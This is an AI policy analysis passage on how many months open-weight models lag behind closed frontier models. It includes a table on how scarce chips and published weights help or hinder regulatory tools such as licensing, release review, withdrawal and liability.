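Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its overall index of ability, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In April, CAISI judged one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind. The true gap may be towards the upper end of these estimates, because developers can train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

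When officials hold back a closed model because it is good at hacking, defenders may gain about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. They might gain more, since developers of open models would have less to copy.

The need for chips and the spread of open weights affect each kind of restriction differently.

| Restriction | Effect of scarce chips and large data centres | Effect of open-weight models that trail by months |
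|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing duties | Help, because few developers need supervision | Hinder little if the tests come before publication |
| Licensing or a moratorium on large training runs | Help most, because officials can find the sites and block chip sales | Hinder somewhat, because people can improve published models with far less computation |
| Review before a closed model's release | Help, because the company controls the servers | Hinder, because the benefit lasts only until an open model catches up |
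| Withdrawal of a model already in use | Help if a company hosts it | Defeat it once people have copies |
| Conditions on use | Help with hosted services, which can monitor customers | Hinder, because people can remove safeguards and run a copy unobserved |
| Liability | Help, because the developer is large and easy to sue | Hinder, because whoever modified or misused the model may be hard to trace |

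Running a model takes chips too. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many users rent them from cloud companies, and a government could require those companies to watch for misuse. This control will weaken as smaller models become capable of the same work.

Governments can reliably restrict an open-weight model only before its developer publishes it. China's approval rules do not clearly cover publication, the American framework exempts open-weight models, and the EU's AI Act leaves the decision to publish largely to the developer.
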